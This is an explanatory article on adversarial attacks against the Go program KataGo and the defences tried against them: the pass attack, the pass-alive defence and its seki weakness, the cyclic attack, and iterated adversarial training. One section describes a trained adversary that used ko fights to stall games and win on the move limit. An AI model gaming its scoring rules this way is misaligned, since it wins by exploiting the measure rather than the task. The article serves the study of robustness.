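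*Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the strategy more accurately, including the corner and the easily captured stones. But it treated 64 visits as looking 64 moves ahead, which makes a very small search sound deep. It took the result as a reminder that neural networks are brittle, again without mentioning the scoring rules. Synced was an exception, as it reported on the scoring argument early.

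### Disagreements of fact and disagreements of standard

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. KataGo's published training games could show whether the network had many chances to learn the danger or almost none. icosaplex's experiment could show whether more training would give broad protection and how much it would weaken KataGo's play. Researchers could also resume the lost games after the second pass to see whether KataGo without search captures the stones once the adversary disputes them, which the human-rules objection depends on.

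Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted those test results. A Go player and Wang can agree about every stone on the final board and about the score under either set of rules, and still disagree about which set defines success. The Reddit critics and Gleave agree that a little search stops the attack, but disagree about whether to judge the network or the whole program. The answer depends on the intended use. Anyone who enters a network without search in a tournament with mechanical scoring has a fault to fix, while someone who reviews their own games with thousands of visits per move can ignore it.

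## The pass-alive defence and how it was received

Wang and colleagues wrote the first fix for the pass attack themselves. To check that KataGo loses because it passes early, they stopped it from doing so and replayed the match. Their fix, the pass-alive defence, ended the pass-adversary's wins, but it also made KataGo's games much longer and created a new weakness that another adversary learned to exploit.

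### How the defence works

Nora Belrose, one of the researchers, built the defence into KataGo's code. It leaves the network and the search alone and changes only the choice of a move afterwards:

1. KataGo searches as usual, or uses its policy head alone if it plays without search. Each legal move, including the pass, then has some probability of being played.
2. The program finds KataGo's own pass-alive territory, the areas where enemy stones could never form a living group.
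3. If KataGo has a legal move anywhere outside that territory, the program sets the probability of passing to zero.
4. KataGo picks one of the remaining moves.

KataGo can therefore pass only if it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The second step needed little new code, because KataGo already had a function that finds this territory.

The researchers wanted KataGo to pass only when passing can't change the result. Nothing the opponent plays inside pass-alive territory can survive, so KataGo loses nothing by leaving it alone. In the invented attack position, White has no pass-alive territory, so the defence would make White play on until it had captured the scattered black stones and divided its area into spaces small enough to qualify as pass-alive. White would also have to play inside Black's corner for as long as it had legal moves there, because those points are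 outside White's territory too.

According to *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, the program usually ends games with the defence automatically once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory, so the players have nothing left to dispute about which stones are dead.

In the final version of the paper, the defence also forbids KataGo to play inside its own pass-alive territory. Wang and colleagues added this ban because KataGo, when prevented from making a pass it was confident in, might otherwise play moves it had little confidence in and eventually lose the territory. Suppose the policy head gives a pass 96%, a harmless move elsewhere 3%, and a move in one of KataGo's own eyes 1%. Once the program removes the pass, the other two moves keep their ratio of three to one, so KataGo would fill its own eye 25% of the time instead of 1%. A pass-alive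 group can survive any series of enemy moves, but if KataGo fills one of the group's two eyes, the opponent may be able to capture the whole group.

### Whether passing causes the losses

The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against Latest with the defence and without search. In another test, it lost all 1,000.

The adversary's 1,600 losses against the defence are much better evidence than the researchers had before. In their earlier sample, KataGo won the only three games in which it didn't pass, but something else about those games might have both kept it from passing and helped it win. With the defence, the researchers controlled when KataGo could pass. If the adversary could still win even one game in 500 on average, it would have had only about a 4% chance of losing all 1,600.

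The simple scripted players also did badly against Latest with the defence, even when it played without search, although the mirror player won very occasionally. The defence helped checkpoint 127 more. This older network had lost every game to the edge and random players, but with the defence it lost only to the mirror player. Early passing therefore explains checkpoint 127's losses to crude play as well as Latest's losses to the trained adversary.

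The pass-adversary had learned its strategy against victims that could pass, and the researchers didn't retrain it for these games. The test shows that this strategy depends on the victim passing, but not that a defended KataGo is safe from an adversary trained against the defence.

### What the defence costs

Defended Latest won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended version when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. If the defence made no difference to strength, Defended Latest would win between 469 and 531 games in about 95% of such matches. Both results fall below that range, so the defence probably weakens KataGo, by about 30 Elo points in each case.

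Search does far better by this measure. A search of 32 visits stops the pass-adversary and, by the rough estimates given earlier, makes Latest about 800 points stronger. The defence makes sense mainly for someone who can't run any search or, like the researchers, wants to study the network without it.

Human opponents would notice the length of the games more than the loss of strength. Against the pass-adversary, the average game grew from 95 moves to 421, nearly as many as the novice on the team had needed to beat it, while professional games typically last 211. Games against people could be shorter, since a person can resign and wouldn't usually scatter hopeless stones around the board. Still, KataGo would keep playing after the result was clear, which Wang and colleagues call frustrating for human opponents. Some people in the online discussions had the same worry.

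The researchers also disliked the defence because it relies on knowledge of Go that people wrote into the program. They consider AlphaZero's main advance over AlphaGo to be that it doesn't need such knowledge, and they would like methods that also work where people lack expertise. A program for another game might have a weakness that no simple algorithm can fix, and people can't write a rule against a weakness they haven't discovered.

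This objection is weaker for KataGo itself, because its developers had already patched several weaknesses by hand. Go programs often misread ladders, long sequences in which one player chases a string diagonally across the board, so KataGo uses a separate algorithm to read them and gives the network the result. Another algorithm counts liberties, because networks sometimes fail to detect that the opponent can capture a large group. Wu also added positions from a complicated opening to KataGo's training. These patches give the network more information or training but leave the choice of move to KataGo, whereas the pass-alive defence overrides KataGo's choice even when passing is the best move.

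### The seki weakness

Passing can be the best move when there is a seki on the board, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Suppose a black string and a white string have no eyes and share their only two liberties. If Black plays on one of them, Black's string has only one liberty left, and White captures it by playing there. If White plays first, Black captures White's string in the same way, so both players should leave the two points empty.

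The defence doesn't account for this. Neither string is pass-alive, because an opponent who could move twice in a row would capture it. The two shared points therefore lie outside KataGo's pass-alive territory, and the defence forbids KataGo to pass as long as it can legally play on them.

Wang and colleagues published an example with KataGo as Black and a seki in the bottom-left corner. Elsewhere, neither player can capture the other's large groups, so the game is over unless someone blunders. The Latest network with 128 visits passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. With the pass-alive defence and the same number of visits, it plays on one of the two shared points in the seki. White then captures Black's stones, takes the whole corner and wins by 25.5 points.

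| | Latest passes | Defended Latest plays in the seki |
|---|---|---|
| Black's points | 187 | 171 |
| White's points | 172 | 190 |
| Points that count for neither | 2 | 0 |
| Komi for White | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Result | Black wins by 8.5 | White wins by 25.5 |

Wang and colleagues give only the two margins. The other numbers follow if komi is 6.5 and the two shared points are the only ones that count for neither side at the start. On those assumptions, White gains 16 of Black's points and the two shared points, which shifts the margin by 34 points in White's favour.

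KataGo's search is little help here. The program removes the pass only after the search has finished, so the search can still include passes on KataGo's later turns. It would not treat letting a seki form as dangerous, because KataGo could pass instead of playing there. By the time the defence forbids the pass, KataGo may have only bad moves left.

The researchers found the problem when they trained an adversary against defended Latest, starting from checkpoint 63, an early KataGo network. This adversary consistently set up similar sekis and beat defended Latest, but it lost to Latest without the defence, so the weakness comes from the defence rather than from KataGo. Sekis may also account for some of the games that defended Latest lost to its undefended copy, although the published win rates don't show how those games went.

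A narrower rule might avoid the problem. The program could forbid KataGo to pass only when KataGo would lose if the opponent also passed, which the program can check by scoring the current board. KataGo would then have to play on in the attack games, where two passes lose, but could pass in the seki example, where two passes win by 8.5 points. However, the opponent doesn't have to pass in reply, and the free move might help it in other ways. The narrower rule would need testing against an adversary trained to beat it, as the original rule did.

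### From a test to a training target

David Wu reportedly saw little need for a fix beyond search. The first version of the attack paper is consistent with this view, suggesting that search may be a viable defence if nobody finds a better way to attack programs that use it. It also proposes training KataGo against the adversary, but warns that this had helped little with simulated robots. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a robot victim against its adversary and then repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat both the retrained victim and the original.

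In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues present the pass-alive defence as a way to verify why KataGo loses. FAR AI later explained that the team developed it to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. The two purposes are compatible, but the second became more important. An adversary trained against a weak victim tends to settle on the first strategy that wins, and against KataGo without search, that strategy is to wait for it to pass early. The adversary then has little reason to look for a strategy that also works against deeper search.

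A new adversary trained against KataGo with the defence learned the cyclic attack. It beat defended KataGo with 4,096 visits in 95.7% of games, nearly as often as it beats KataGo without the defence. These games usually continue until the status of every point is settled. Human players would score those boards the same way as Tromp-Taylor rules, so the criticism that the adversary wins on a technicality doesn't apply to this attack.

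Wu responded to the cyclic attack by changing KataGo's training. In December 2022, he wrote that he had spent several hours adding examples by hand, including the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of self-play games then started from positions related to the attack. Several months later, the updated networks beat the original cyclic adversary in most games even without search, but the researchers could retrain the adversary to beat them again. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, contrasts the cyclic attack with the pass exploit, which the team could patch by hand.

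A hand-written rule works against the pass attack because the fatal move is always a pass, which a program can easily recognise and forbid. The fatal mistakes in the cyclic attack are ordinary moves that would be fine in other positions. To forbid them, a rule would have to judge correctly whether the ring-shaped group is in danger, and the attack works because KataGo misjudges this.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the one that the Reddit user icosaplex had proposed for the pass attack, but they used the cyclic attack. They trained Latest further on a mixture of self-play and games against the adversary, then retrained the adversary against the result, and repeated this nine times. Given at least 16 visits, each new network usually beat the adversary it had trained against. But a newly trained adversary won 81% of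 games against the last network at 512 visits, even though its training used less than 5% as much compute as that network's.

The additional training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original Latest beat the last of the nine networks in 66% of games, an advantage of about 115 Elo points. That is nearly four times the drop caused by the pass-alive defence, but some of it may be due to other changes, because the team kept the experiment simple by training only under Tromp-Taylor rules and turning off several features of KataGo's usual self-play.

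This lends some support to the earlier argument that training KataGo to spot strange positions would weaken its ordinary play. It is weaker evidence about the pass attack, because avoiding a losing pass requires the network to recognise that the score would be bad if the game ended now, whereas resisting the cyclic attack requires it to judge many differently shaped groups long before the opponent captures them. Training might teach the first skill more easily and reliably, but a separate experiment would be needed to test this.

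### Longer games and the move limit

Tseng and colleagues still used the pass-alive defence whenever they trained an adversary against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, to keep the adversary from learning what they call the degenerate pass attack. They did this even with KataGo networks from 2023 and 2024.

The longer games caused a new problem while one adversary was training against a network from December 2023. Several games reached KataGo's limit of 1,600 moves, so Tseng and colleagues lowered the limit to 900 on the full board. They later noticed that the adversary was using ko fights to prolong many games. In a ko fight, the players take turns capturing single stones at the same place and have to play elsewhere between captures.

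When a training game reached the limit, the program normally decided the winner by scoring the board as it stood. An adversary could thus learn to stall when it was ahead on the current score but would lose if play continued. The pass attack exploits the same gap between the current score and the likely result, but in that attack KataGo itself ends the game.

Tseng and colleagues first counted every game that reached the limit as a loss for the adversary, and the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. When they made the penalty larger than that for the worst possible ordinary loss, the share fell to zero. The adversary then found a different way to win, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the adversary uses them to revive a dead group. The adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

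### An adversary that passes first

Another adversary in the 2024 work passes for its first few moves. In one published game, it doesn't place a stone until move 9. Tseng and colleagues call it the stall-adversary and trained it against the last of their nine retrained networks. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, it won 91.5% of games when that network used 512 visits, but 5% at 4,096 visits.

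If the adversary plays Black and opens with a pass, White can pass too and immediately win by the 6.5 points of komi. KataGo doesn't do so because a default setting, conservativePass, stops it from ending the game there. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black.

KataGo lost in 2022 because it passed too early. In this attack, it could win by passing, but its settings prevent it from doing so. After its opening passes, the adversary still has to build a ring-shaped trap and capture KataGo's group to win. Tseng and colleagues expect that they would have found another cyclic attack if they had trained with conservativePass off.

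It is unclear why the adversary passes. The project's page suggests that the unusual number of stones on the board might confuse the network, perhaps because such positions resemble those from very early in KataGo's training, when it might pass at random in the opening. Passing might also suit the way the adversary tends to arrange its stones elsewhere. It was at least safe in training, because the pass-alive defence kept KataGo from answering with a second pass when it had fewer than 100 visits, and conservativePass did the same when it had more.

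### KataGo's passing settings and current networks

In version 1.12.4, KataGo's developers added an option called enablePassingHacks, which helps the search handle unlikely passes. It is meant for positions where the network makes a bad misjudgement that search could normally correct. The release notes call it a crude hack. It is on by default when KataGo analyses games or plays through GTP, the standard text interface for Go programs, and off everywhere else.

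This default matters to anyone repeating the 2022 experiments with a newer version. Wang and colleagues ran most of their games with KataGo's match command, not GTP or analysis, so the option would be off unless the experimenter turned it on. Tseng and colleagues turned it on for victims in some of their training runs, together with conservativePass and fillDameBeforePass, which refers to filling neutral points before passing.

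None of this repairs the network itself. enablePassingHacks corrects a fault in the search, so it can't help when KataGo plays without search. It might improve the network indirectly, because the policy head learns to imitate the search, but the option is off by default in self-play. The release's other change made the search take more account of rules that require players to capture dead stones. That change could affect the network through self-play if such positions come up there.

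KataGo has since reached version 1.18.1. It is unclear whether its current networks are still vulnerable to the pass attack when they play without search. Tseng and colleagues' experiments can't answer this, because they kept the pass-alive defence on for the victims most likely to pass too early. This choice suggests that they still considered the attack a risk with the newer networks.

Playing the old pass-adversary against a current network would be only a partial test. The adversary does poorly even against checkpoint 127, which loses to random moves, so a poor result against a new network wouldn't show that the network is safe. The edge and random players would be a better first check because they aren't tuned to any one network. If they failed too, someone could train a new pass-adversary from scratch, with the defence and friendlyPassOk both off.
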